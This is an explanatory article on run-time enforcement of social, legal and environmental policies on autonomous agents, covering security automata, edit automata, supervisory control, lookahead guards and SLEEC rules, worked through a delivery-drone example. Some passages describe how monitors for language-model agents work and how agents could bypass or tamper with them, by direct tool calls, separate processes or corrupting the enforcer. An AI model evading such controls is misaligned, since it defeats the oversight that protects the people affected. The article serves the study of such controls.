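# Enforcing social, legal and environmental policies on autonomous agents while they run

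## What does it mean to enforce a policy on an agent while it runs?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a human choosing each one. Examples include robots, self-driving cars, drones, and programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call, for instance to send an email, move money or run code. Run-time enforcement means checking such an agent against explicit rules while it runs and intervening before it breaks one. The idea comes from computer security, where operating systems have checked each request to open a file for decades.

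Autonomy is a matter of degree. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside human supervision, but they also describe a robot that plans its own path towards a goal set by a remote controller. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, classify thermostats and lifts as merely automated because they pursue very simple goals with a fixed control rule. They describe an autonomous agent as one that repeatedly perceives its surroundings, updates an internal model of them, selects goals, plans a sequence of commands and sends these to motors or other actuators. For safe driving, they put one cycle at around a tenth of a second. A check on each action has to fit inside that cycle, after the agent plans its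 commands and before it sends them to the actuators.

An invented delivery drone makes the rest of the vocabulary concrete. It carries parcels across a town and picks its own route and height. Four rules apply to it:

- The law bars it from a hospital's restricted airspace.
- People in the town expect it not to hover low over an occupied schoolyard, though no statute says so.
- An environmental rule forbids it to overfly a heron colony in the breeding season.
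- It has a duty to report any incident, such as a dropped parcel, within ten minutes.

Each of these is a norm, meaning a rule of a society, legal or informal, that obliges, permits or prohibits something. A norm turns into a policy when somebody writes it down as an explicit rule about what the agent must, may or must not do. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 seminar, place policies between norms on one side and software mechanisms on the other, and they require a policy to be something that a machine can process. (In reinforcement learning "policy" has another meaning, the function that picks an agent's actions. A policy in the sense of enforcement is a limit on what that function may do.)

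The trace is the ordered record of what the agent has observed and done so far. A monitor reads the trace and reports whether the agent has kept or broken a policy. An enforcer is a monitor that can also intervene. It intervenes at the enforcement point, which lies between the agent's decision and the effect of that decision. On the drone, that might be the connection between the route planner and the flight controller that drives the rotors.

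### One cycle, step by step

Suppose it is April, the herons are breeding, and the drone's planner proposes a straight path across the colony to the next address. The enforcer intercepts the proposal before it reaches the flight controller. It gathers the facts the policy mentions, here the planned path, the date and the colony's boundary, along with any relevant part of the trace. It evaluates the policy on those facts and reaches a verdict, in this case that the flight would violate the policy. Then it intervenes, perhaps by refusing the path and returning the reason to the planner. The proposal, verdict and outcome go into the trace, and the cycle repeats with the planner's next proposal.

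The trace matters because whether an action violates a policy can depend on what happened before it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), on which much later theory builds, gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The enforcer has two states. It starts in a state that allows every message, and moves to a state that allows none once the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the enforcer stops the program. The drone's reporting duty also requires the enforcer to remember earlier events, because silence is acceptable until an incident appears in the trace.

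Enforcers for language-model agents follow this pattern closely. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor with two paths. The observation path records messages, tool calls, tool results and the links between events that may depend on one another. The enforcement path intercepts each proposed action, gathers the relevant facts and checks them against a policy written in Datalog, a logic language restricted enough that the policy engine always returns a verdict. FORGE releases an action only if the rules permit it and none prohibits it. When it denies an action, it sends structured feedback to the agent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists FORGE among seven systems that lay the groundwork for controlling high-risk actions, so the basic cycle is now fairly widely accepted among people who build such systems.

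Enforcing a policy includes keeping a good record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an office agent that is about to send an email. The enforcer intercepts the email, checks the draft against a data-handling policy, asks for human approval if the configuration requires it, and writes a signed, timestamped record whether or not the email is sent. However, such records capture which program carried out the action more reliably than they capture the chain of people and programs that delegated the task.

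A robot's action takes time, and an approval at the start may not hold until the end. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore describes the state of the enforcing layer at time *t* with four components:

$$R_t = (\Pi_t, \Gamma_t, \Omega_t, \Lambda_t)$$

Here Π is the set of active policies, Γ the context (including the environment and who holds authority), Ω the live observations, and Λ the state of interventions such as approvals, interruptions and rollbacks. For the drone, Π holds the four rules, Γ includes the breeding season, Ω includes the current position, and Λ might include an operator's permission for an unusual landing. If wind pushes the drone toward the hospital halfway through a flight, Ω changes, and the enforcer has to interrupt a flight it had approved.

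### What an enforcer can do

The bluntest intervention is to shut the agent down, which Schneider's theory assumes. Schneider grants that termination "might seem draconian" and also considers notifying the program so it can try another step. *More Enforceable Security Policies* develops enforcers that suppress or insert actions while the program keeps running. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) uses suppression, insertion and replacement. The following list includes these interventions and others that involve waiting, people and penalties.

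| Intervention | What the enforcer does | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Passes the action on unchanged | A route over a car park goes ahead |
| Block | Withholds the action (suppression) | A path into hospital airspace never reaches the flight controller |
| Replace | Substitutes a compliant action | The drone flies a detour around the heron colony |
| Delay | Holds the action until the policy permits it | A delivery next to the school waits until the break is over |
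| Add an action | Does something that the agent left out (insertion) | An incident report goes out in the ninth minute |
| Ask a human | Holds the action until a person decides | An operator rules on an emergency landing in the schoolyard |
| Penalise afterwards | Lets the action happen and imposes a cost later | The drone loses access to a district after hovering too low |

The last row is a sanction, which can apply only if the agent was able to commit the violation, whereas regimentation makes the violation impossible. Asking a human changes how much the agent decides alone. In some systems, the set of decisions that need a human changes during operation, which is called adjustable autonomy.

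Blocking an action is often safe for software, because a blocked email stays a draft, but it may not be safe for a drone in the air. If the enforcer refuses every onward move while the drone is low over the schoolyard, the drone hovers there, and hovering there is the violation. An enforcer for a physical machine therefore needs a fallback action that complies with the policies. It also needs control over what it is supposed to stop. Schneider points out that an enforcer can halt a program but cannot halt the passage of time, which is a problem for a duty with a ten-minute deadline.

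The two usual standards for judging an enforcer are soundness and transparency. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) calls an enforcer sound if it always upholds the policy, and transparent if it intervenes only when necessary and leaves a well-behaved system essentially unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since locking the drone in a shed would satisfy the policies that protect the hospital, the school and the herons. It is harder to uphold the policy while leaving the agent free to choose among many compliant actions, a quality usually called permissiveness.

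### Verification, enforcement and validation

In the literature, "runtime verification" usually means watching a system and "runtime enforcement" means intervening in it. Cassar explains that in runtime verification the monitor passively receives events and flags violations, while in runtime enforcement it anticipates a violation and counters it before it happens. He also describes runtime adaptation, in which the monitor may let a violation occur and then change the system to reduce the damage or prevent a repeat.

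*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model agents. In prospective mode, a policy engine evaluates each proposed action before execution and can prevent a violation. In retrospective mode, the engine checks logs afterwards and can only raise alerts, for example after the drone has flown over the heron colony.

"Run-time validation" has no settled definition. Broadly, it means checking an agent's behaviour against its policies while the agent operates. This covers both established terms, verification, which is the check alone, and enforcement, which is the check plus the power to act on the result. Computer security has long used "validation" in roughly this way. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a plan for the US Air Force, includes a section on the design of a "reference validation mechanism", the part of a system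 that checks each access to data or programs.

Readers from software engineering may understand "validation" differently. De Vos and colleagues use "validation" for whether a policy captures what the people concerned need, "verification" for whether the agents' interactions as designed respect the policy, and "compliance" for whether their actual interactions deviate from it. Run-time validation in the broad sense is closest to their "compliance".

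### Why checks before release leave a gap

The obvious alternative is to prove, before an agent is switched on, that it will not violate the policy. Schneider says that a program with such a proof needs no run-time enforcement. Proof is the better option where it works, but it is seldom possible. Cassar notes that it becomes exponentially harder as software grows, because the number of states to examine grows so quickly. A proof about an agent also depends on a model of the agent's surroundings. Sifakis and Harel argue that those surroundings are too complex for the model-based methods that served the aerospace and car industries well. A proof for the drone would have to cover every gust of wind, every temporary crane and every class that goes outside early.

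Testing is less demanding but gives weaker assurance. Anderson considered "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into computer systems to expose their flaws. If a team failed, he wrote, the only possible conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. He added that no known team had failed so far. Likewise, a thousand test flights without a violation provide little evidence about a flight made when the school has moved its sports day.

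Training a machine-learning model to behave well changes what it tends to do. A drone rewarded in training for avoiding herons will probably avoid them most of the time, but nothing in it checks a particular flight path against the rule. Sifakis and Harel say that no rigorous validation techniques exist for systems that rely on machine learning from end to end.

Training, testing and proof also concern the agent as it was at release. If it keeps learning, or if the manufacturer updates critical software over the air, as Sifakis and Harel observe of autonomous vehicles, the evidence is about an earlier version.

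A run-time check avoids much of this because it only has to judge the current action, but this is also its weakness. The enforcer in Schneider's theory has a record of the steps taken so far but no information about future steps or about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. It is therefore much better suited to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, than to guarantees that something good eventually will. For this reason, researchers who work on enforcement tend to present it as a complement to earlier checks. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes breaking a requirement into smaller properties, some of which an enforcer can then uphold during operation. Sifakis and Harel also see a trend toward run-time assurance, but they still regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate a whole system of interacting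 agents.

### Three conditions behind every guarantee

Run-time enforcement guarantees that no action that breaks the policy will take effect, as long as every relevant action reaches the enforcer, the enforcer's information is true, and the agent cannot alter the enforcer. These three conditions come from Schneider's discussion of what could subvert an enforcement mechanism.

Getting every relevant action to the enforcer is difficult. The rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the enforcer recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that a program may contain many, some obvious and others hard to find. Agents that can write and run code make this harder. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, they can in principle bypass the enforcement point by calling a tool directly, starting a separate process or modifying the environment in which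 they run. The drone has the same problem if a second program on board can send commands straight to the flight controller.

An enforcer also needs true information, because it judges a description of the world. If the herons have moved to another wood and the map still shows the old one, the enforcer will guard an empty wood and approve a flight over the nests. Fisher and colleagues mention a car that breaks the speed limit because it has an incorrect belief about the limit. An enforcer that relied on the same information would let the car speed, which is a good reason to give the enforcer its own sources. Even then some error will remain, because sensor data can be ambiguous or imprecise. Sifakis and Harel doubt that better observation can remove the uncertainty completely. True information is probably the hardest condition to meet for machines in the open world, since careful software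 design cannot guarantee it.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with the enforcer. Anderson worried that a hostile user could modify an operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls, and he saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. Schneider requires that the controlled program be unable to write to the enforcer's memory or rules. Some designs also save time with a filter that forwards only events that could change the enforcer's state, and Schneider notes that a program able to corrupt this filter can defeat the enforcer without touching it.

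## Which policies can be enforced at run time, and which cannot?

Even an enforcer that meets all three conditions cannot uphold every policy. Which policies it can uphold depends on their form and on what the enforcer can do to the agent. Computer scientists have proved fairly exact results about both, most of which build on Schneider's 2000 paper.

### Safety and liveness

The theory treats an execution as a sequence of actions, which may be finite or go on for ever. The policies that matter most here are tests, written P, that each execution σ passes or fails. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, defined a safety property as a test with the following feature for every execution σ:

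$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\, \tau \succeq \sigma' : \neg P(\tau)$$

Here σ′ is a finite beginning of σ, and τ is any execution that starts with σ′. The formula means that every violation happens at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair it. Once the delivery drone has entered the hospital's airspace, nothing it does later makes the flight compliant.

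With a liveness property, by contrast, it is never too late. Every finite execution has some continuation that complies:

$$\forall\, \sigma \text{ finite} \;\; \exists\, \tau \succeq \sigma : P(\tau)$$

"Report every incident eventually" is a liveness property, because the drone could still send a report no matter how long it has been silent. Adding a deadline, as in "Report every incident within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a report sent after the deadline cannot undo the violation.

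### What an enforcer can achieve by halting

Schneider shows that an enforcer which can only halt the agent enforces safety properties and nothing beyond them.

An enforcer observes only one execution, so a policy must be checkable on each execution separately. This excludes some familiar policies, such as Schneider's example of information flow. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which one execution cannot show. A rule that the drone company must treat customers alike may have the same problem, if "alike" means that the same order from another district would have gone out just as fast. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow really enforce a stricter policy that implies the intended one. Similarly, the drone company could forbid its scheduling software to use the customer's district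 at all.

The enforcer cannot know what the agent will do later, so it must stop the agent as soon as the trace violates the policy, even if a later action might have corrected the violation. Every continuation of a violating trace must therefore also violate the policy. The enforcer must also act after finitely many steps, so every violating execution must have a finite prefix that already violates the policy. A policy that meets these requirements is a safety property.

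Halting enforcers are easy to combine. A designer can run one for each policy, and together they enforce all the policies, because stopping additional executions never violates a safety property. For the same reason, an enforcer for a strict policy also enforces any laxer policy that the strict one implies, although it will stop some agents that comply with the laxer policy.

Schneider describes these enforcers as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, at least one of which is a starting state, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and action. If there is no next state, the automaton rejects the action and the enforcer halts the agent.

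In the drone example, the route to the hospital could be a street of four cells, numbered 3 to 0. The drone starts in cell 3, and cell 0 lies inside the restricted airspace. The automaton has three states, 3, 2 and 1, each named after the drone's current cell. "Forward" leads from state 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1, "back" leads the other way, and "hold" leaves the state unchanged. State 1 has no "forward" transition, so the drone never enters cell 0 and that cell needs no state. A short trace follows.

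| Proposed action | State before | Enforcer's response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3 | Allows it | 2 |
| Hold | 2 | Allows it | 2 |
| Forward | 2 | Allows it | 1 |
| Forward | 1 | Halts the drone | None |

Halting would have to mean hovering in cell 1, which complies with the airspace rule.

Suppose the same enforcer must make the drone eventually report every incident. The drone has dropped a parcel but not yet reported it. If the enforcer halts the drone at once, it may block a report the drone was about to send. If it lets the drone carry on, it faces the same choice after every later action, and it never has a reason to stop the drone even if the drone never reports the incident.

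A halting enforcer cannot make the drone report an incident. At most, it can forbid the drone to do anything else until it has reported. Schneider gives a commercial example, in which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except deliver the service. He points out that the seller can still comply by doing nothing. Similarly, the drone could comply by hovering without reporting until its battery ran out.

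### What suppressing and inserting actions adds

Ligatti and colleagues showed that run-time monitors they call edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. Many security researchers had taken Schneider's result to mean that no run-time monitor could. At each step, an edit automaton either suppresses the action the agent is attempting or inserts one of its own, depending on that action and the automaton's current state. These two operations also let it allow an action, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and halt the agent, by suppressing everything from then on.

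Ligatti and colleagues turn soundness and transparency, the two usual standards for an enforcer, into formulas. Let σ be what the agent tries to do and τ what the enforcer lets out into the world:

$$P(\tau) \quad \text{(soundness)} \qquad\qquad P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \sigma \cong \tau \quad \text{(transparency)}$$

The designer chooses what counts as equivalent (written ≅). The strictest choice requires τ to be identical to σ, and the results that follow use this definition.

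Under this standard, halting enforcers can enforce every safety property that meets two mild conditions: a computer must be able to decide whether a finite execution complies, and doing nothing must comply. Edit automata can enforce more properties because they can suppress the agent's actions while making it appear to the agent that the actions have gone through. If the suppressed sequence turns out to comply, the automaton releases all of it. Databases similarly hold back the steps of a transaction until the whole transaction is valid.

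A policy might require any program that takes an action to eventually carry out an audit. This is a liveness property, and an enforcer that can only halt the program cannot uphold it. An edit automaton can, by withholding all actions until the program performs the audit and then releasing them. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, so the policy is still satisfied.

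This technique covers what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite execution complies with a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply, so the automaton keeps reaching points at which it can release what it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property if there are at least two files. The program could always open the next file before closing the previous one, so the automaton might never reach a point at which every file was closed and it could safely release the backlog.

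It is doubtful how much of this carries over to agents that act in the world. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen what the program does with the reply, because no reply comes until the email is sent. Nor can it hold back an action and perform it later if the effect depends on when the action happens. That rules out holding back most of what a drone does, since a command to the rotors is useless half a minute later. The monitor also cannot insert some actions, for example those that require a secret key it lacks. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues also object that it remains unclear how an edit automaton and the system it controls are supposed to interact in general. They note that a later model by Ligatti and Reddy deals with this by having the monitor return results to the program.

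For physical agents, then, the power to insert an action is probably worth more than the power to hold a long sequence back.

### Events that an enforcer can only observe

Halting a program cannot enforce some safety properties, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, halting can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

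Basin and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory. They divide events into those that the enforcer can prevent, which they call controllable, and those that it can only observe. A tick of the clock is only observable, and so is a component failure or a gust of wind. They compare two policies, both of which are safety properties in the ordinary sense:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
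- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units, unless it stops in the meantime.

The login policy is enforceable even though the enforcer cannot prevent a failure. When the enforcer observes one, it starts counting ticks and blocks every login until enough have passed.

An enforcer cannot enforce the delivery policy by halting the system. Suppose a request is followed by three ticks and no delivery. The enforcer has to accept this trace, because the system could still deliver before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the trace violates the policy, and the enforcer could not have blocked that tick.

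The two policies differ in the kind of event that completes the violation. Basin and colleagues prove that a halting enforcer exists for a policy exactly when the policy meets three conditions. First, every violating execution must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant and that does not end in an only-observable event. Second, a computer must be able to decide which finite traces can still lead to a compliant execution. Third, the empty trace must comply. They also assume that a computer can decide which finite traces are possible at all. Schneider had shown that a policy must be a safety property to be enforceable, whereas these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

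A designer can therefore find out before release whether a policy is enforceable, though the check may take a lot of computation. For policies written as finite automata, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is harder still for policies written in a temporal logic with deadlines. For automata with an unlimited stack as memory, however, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

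The drone's reporting duty has the same form as the delivery policy. The enforcer can only observe the incident and the passing minutes, so it cannot enforce the ten-minute deadline by halting. It can enforce the deadline if it may send the report itself. It starts a timer when it observes a dropped parcel, resets the timer if the drone reports, and sends a report if the drone has not done so by late in the ninth minute. This enforcer is sound and does not interfere with drones that report sooner. It is not quite transparent, because it also sends a report when the drone would have reported in the tenth minute.

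The same power would also let the enforcer uphold "report eventually", but with a greater loss of transparency. Without a deadline, the enforcer has no last safe moment to wait for. Whenever it sends the report, it pre-empts some drone that would have complied by reporting later.

All of this assumes that the enforcer can insert the report. To do so, it needs a working radio, credentials to file in the operator's name, and enough information about the incident to make the report useful.

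### Computing the least restrictive enforcer

Control engineers had met the problem of unpreventable events in the 1980s, while working on factories. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes a machine that can be idle, working or down. Once it starts a job, it either finishes and becomes idle or breaks down and waits for repair. In their theory, a controller called a supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them. It can prevent the machine from starting a job, but not from breaking down. In the original theory, it also cannot force an event to happen.

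Let L be the set of all event sequences that the machine can produce, and Σᵤ the set of events that the supervisor cannot disable. Suppose the supervisor wants to confine the machine to a smaller set of sequences K. Writing K̄ for all the beginnings of sequences in K, the standard condition is:

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \;\subseteq\; \overline{K}$$

A set K is controllable if, whenever the machine has stayed within K so far and an unpreventable event can happen next, the result still lies within K.

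Basin and colleagues ask whether an enforcer can uphold a policy exactly as written. If it cannot, control engineers usually look for how much of the permitted behaviour can be kept. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduce the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable set inside the set of legal sequences. Wonham and Ramadge (1984), in *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language*, show how to compute it. The procedure starts with all the legal sequences and repeatedly applies an operator that shrinks the set until it stops changing. For systems with finitely many states, this takes finitely many rounds.

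Suppose a rule says that the factory machine must never break down. The machine could break down after starting any job, so the procedure removes every sequence in which it starts one. Only the empty sequence remains, so the least restrictive supervisor that guarantees no breakdowns never lets the machine start.

The drone fares better. Suppose that a gust can push it one cell towards the hospital, and that it always moves back before anything else happens. The security automaton above lets the drone fly into cell 1, where a gust would carry it into the restricted airspace. The procedure therefore removes every flight in which the drone enters cell 1 without being pushed there. In the remaining flights, the drone flies no further than cell 2. A gust there pushes it into cell 1, but it then moves back, so the procedure stops. The supervisor blocks "forward" in cell 2, one cell earlier than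 before. If two gusts could come in a row, the drone would have to stop at cell 3, and with no limit on gusts in a row, it could not fly on this street at all.

One enforcer is at least as permissive as another if, after every possible trace, it allows every action that the other allows. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) use this ordering in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* and prefer the more permissive enforcer because it gives agents greater autonomy. Transparency is a stricter requirement, under which the enforcer must leave every compliant execution alone. The supervisor in the gust example is the most permissive one that guarantees the rule, but it is not transparent, because it keeps the drone out of cell 1 even on a calm day, when entering would do no harm.

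*Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994) extended the theory to systems with timing and showed that maximally permissive supervisors exist there too. The main practical obstacle is the number of states. Ramadge and Wonham say that the basic computations grow only polynomially with the number of states, but that this number can grow exponentially with the number of components. For example, ten drones, each on a street of three cells, have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint positions.

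### How far ahead an enforcer must look

Computing the supervisor requires examining the whole model in advance. An enforcer with less time might look only a few steps ahead at each decision. Alechina and colleagues work out how this limits enforcement when the enforcer must make violations impossible. Their enforcer is a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states that the agents may enter. A guard must always leave the agents at least one permitted next state; otherwise the agents are in deadlock. It enforces a norm if every run it permits complies with the norm, and enforces it perfectly if it also permits every run that complies.

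In one of their examples, the agents choose between two branches at the start. One passes through two harmless states and then an unavoidable violation, while the other stays harmless forever. For the drone, one route leads downwind for two cells and then into the hospital's airspace, with too little battery to turn back, and the other leads to a landing pad. A guard that looks three steps ahead detects the violation and blocks the downwind route. If it looks only two steps ahead, it finds two harmless cells and allows the route. After one move it can detect the violation, but the drone no longer has a compliant move.

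A short horizon is therefore harmful because it lets agents enter dead ends, which can be as long as the model permits. Alechina and colleagues show that for the simplest safety norms, which say that some condition must always hold, looking as many steps ahead as the model has states is enough. Some norms need a horizon as long as the longest path through the model that never revisits a state. In a model of any realistic size, this means looking many steps ahead for every action.

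There are two ways around this. If the agent can always stay where it is without violating the norm, a horizon of one step is enough, provided a compliant run exists from the start. A hovering drone meets this condition while its battery lasts. The other way is to compute in advance which states to avoid. For norms that forbid certain states, an algorithm starts with a list of those states and repeatedly adds every state from which all moves lead to a state already on the list, until the list stops growing. At run time the guard can then enforce the norm perfectly with one step of lookahead, by checking whether the next state is on the list. The algorithm's running time grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

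Obligations without a deadline are harder to enforce. Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard with a long enough horizon can enforce norms of the form "eventually do this" wherever compliance is possible in the model, but in general not perfectly. To make sure the drone eventually lands, a guard has to forbid further flying at some point, and any limit it sets rules out flights that would have landed a little later.

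### Where the guarantees break down

These theorems are about sequences of symbols. Alechina and colleagues assume that the guard has a finite model of everything the agents could do, and that it observes and remembers the past perfectly, but neither assumption is safe in the open world.

Suppose the drone's position reading is wrong by one cell. The drone is in cell 1, but the security automaton is in state 2 and allows "forward". The drone enters the restricted airspace while the enforcer's record shows a compliant flight. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the sequence that reached the enforcer did comply. The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the error is never more than one cell, the enforcer can keep the drone one cell further from the airspace. This enforces a stricter policy, which blocks some moves that the original policy allows. If the error has no known limit, no margin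 can guarantee compliance. Alternatively, the enforcer could keep a list of all the cells where the drone might be and refuse any move that could lead into the airspace from one of them. As the readings get worse, the list grows and the enforcer refuses more moves.

A wrong model does similar damage. The supervisor that turned the drone back at cell 2 relied on the claim that gusts never come twice in a row, which the computation doesn't test. It doesn't test the classification of events either. A designer who lists "hold" as always available is assuming that the battery never runs out, and a guard that depends on "hold" will reach a dead end when the battery is empty.

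*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the older theory in modelling the physical world. Its enforcer represents speed and distance with differential equations, so it can act between clock ticks as well as on them. In the worked example, a car with a faulty cruise controller must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, and the controller sends a command to accelerate. The enforcer delays the first such command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap is large enough. It inserts a command to hold the speed at 5.22 seconds, suppresses another command to accelerate at 9 seconds, and inserts a command to slow down at about 10.67 seconds. Without the enforcer, the controller's commands bring the car closer than 10 metres.

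The example assumes that the car in front travels at a constant 50 kilometres per hour. Like a proof before release, the enforcer's prediction is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the car in front brakes hard just after a measurement, the gap closes faster than the enforcer predicted. The measurement at the next tick would reveal the error, but by then a command to slow down may come too late. The designer could instead assume that the car in front might brake as hard as it physically can at any moment. The prediction would then be much more reliable, but the enforcer would have to keep a much larger gap in ordinary traffic.

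## How does a written law or social norm become something a machine can check?

The results on enforceability assume a test that every execution either passes or fails. Laws are rarely written as such tests, and many customs have never been written down. Somebody has to write the test and, in the process, settle questions that the law or custom leaves open.

The delivery drone is expected not to hover low over an occupied schoolyard. To check this, an enforcer needs a height for "low", a duration for "hover", and some way to tell whether anyone is in the yard. The operator might define a violation as staying below 30 metres over the yard for more than five seconds while the camera detects at least one person there. A machine can check this rule, but the rule also permits hovering at 31 metres, which would annoy the school just as much.

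### Obligations, prohibitions and deadlines

Logicians analyse norms with deontic logic, which has operators for obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P). The standard version defines prohibition and permission in terms of obligation:

$$F(p) = O(\neg p) \qquad\qquad P(p) = \neg O(\neg p)$$

An agent is prohibited from doing p if it has an obligation not to do p, and it is permitted to do p if it has no such obligation. An agent can violate an obligation or a prohibition, but not a permission. For example, if an operator permits the drone to land in the schoolyard, the drone breaks no rule by landing somewhere else. Permissions matter mainly because they lift prohibitions, so formal rules often express them as exceptions.

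The designer also has to decide what happens when no rule mentions an action. Under the definition above, the agent may go ahead. FORGE, the monitor for language-model agents, would block the action.

Deontic logic on its own has no clock. Temporal logic adds operators for order and time, including □ ("at every moment from now on"), ◇ ("at some moment from now on") and "until". A rule that the drone must stay on the ground until a technician has inspected it needs only "until". The duty to report a dropped parcel within ten minutes needs a deadline as well:

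$$\Box\,(\text{drop} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 10}\ \text{report})$$

This reads, "At every moment, if the drone drops a parcel, then at some moment within the next ten minutes it sends a report." Without the subscript, the formula would require only that the drone eventually send a report, which is a liveness property.

Even this short formula requires interpreting the original wording, which left open whether one report can cover several incidents. If the drone drops one parcel at 12:00 and another at 12:04, then sends a single report at 12:06, the formula counts both duties as met. If the authorities want a report for each parcel, the formula would have to match each report to its incident.

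Some programming languages for law have temporal and deontic operators built in. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) gives the example of LLD, a "Language for Legal Discourse", which extends logic programming with these operators to reason about actions and obligations.

### Defaults and exceptions

Few nurses or lawyers can check a formula like the one above, although they may know the norm much better than the engineer does. SLEEC rules are an attempt to give everyone something they can read. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule is a default followed by any number of exceptions:

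```
when C0 then O0
  unless C1 in which case O1
  unless C2 in which case O2
```

Each C is a condition that the agent can detect, and each O is something it must then do. Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, adopt a precise version of this, in which the agent must do Oᵢ when

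$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_i \wedge \neg C_{i+1}$$

The agent goes down the list until a condition fails, then acts on the last one that held.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. Their rule S2 covers pauses during a training session. It starts from the common-sense idea that the robot should let people rest, encourage them without nagging if they give up early, and get help if they are hurt. Written as a SLEEC rule, it has a default and three exceptions.

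| Part of rule S2 | Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless | The patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient |
| Unless | The robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask for the patient's input on a screen |
| Unless | The exercises have caused a physical problem | Tell the patient that the session is suspended, and alert a nurse |

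A compiler then turns the rule into an Abstract State Machine, a formal model that a computer can run. Simplified, the code for S2 amounts to this:

```
if training_time and not exercising:
    if not too_few_repetitions:   show next exercise after 1 minute
    else if not encouraged:       encourage the patient
    else if not physical_problem: ask on the screen
    else:                         suspend session and alert nurse
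```

Suppose a patient has to do ten repetitions but stops after six. The robot has already encouraged her, and the exercise has hurt her knee. All three exceptions apply, and the robot follows the one about physical problems because it comes last. It suspends the session and alerts a nurse. If her knee were fine, the robot would ask her on the screen how she wants to continue.

Now suppose she finishes all ten repetitions and then stops with the same sore knee. She did as many repetitions as expected, so the first exception's condition is false and the code never reaches the part about her knee. The default applies, and after a minute the robot shows her the next exercise.

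De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would react in proportion and tell a lack of motivation from an injury before interrupting a session. They say the robot's ordinary program, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems. That division is reasonable, but a sore knee after a full set is not obviously severe, and both the rules and the program could easily fail to cover it.

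*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the same construction a different meaning. In its SLEEC language, one true exception is enough to set the default aside, so the patient with the sore knee would get a nurse. Two teams working on SLEEC rules would therefore get opposite behaviour from nearly identical sentences, and a nurse who approved the rule in English could not tell which behaviour she had approved.

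### From principles to rules

Calinescu and colleagues survey the available methods for producing rules like S2 and arrange these methods in five stages. Their example is ALMI, a home-care robot that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments.

The developers begin by listing what the agent can perceive and do, since these abilities affect which norms are relevant and which the agent can follow. For example, using a camera to spot a fallen person raises privacy concerns, and a robot can't fulfil a duty of care towards that person unless it has some way to call for help.

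They then elicit the rules together with ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users. A principle such as respect for autonomy is too abstract for a sensor, so the group looks for a proxy, meaning something observable that can stand in for it. For ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition. This leads to two rules about emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
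- When it finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

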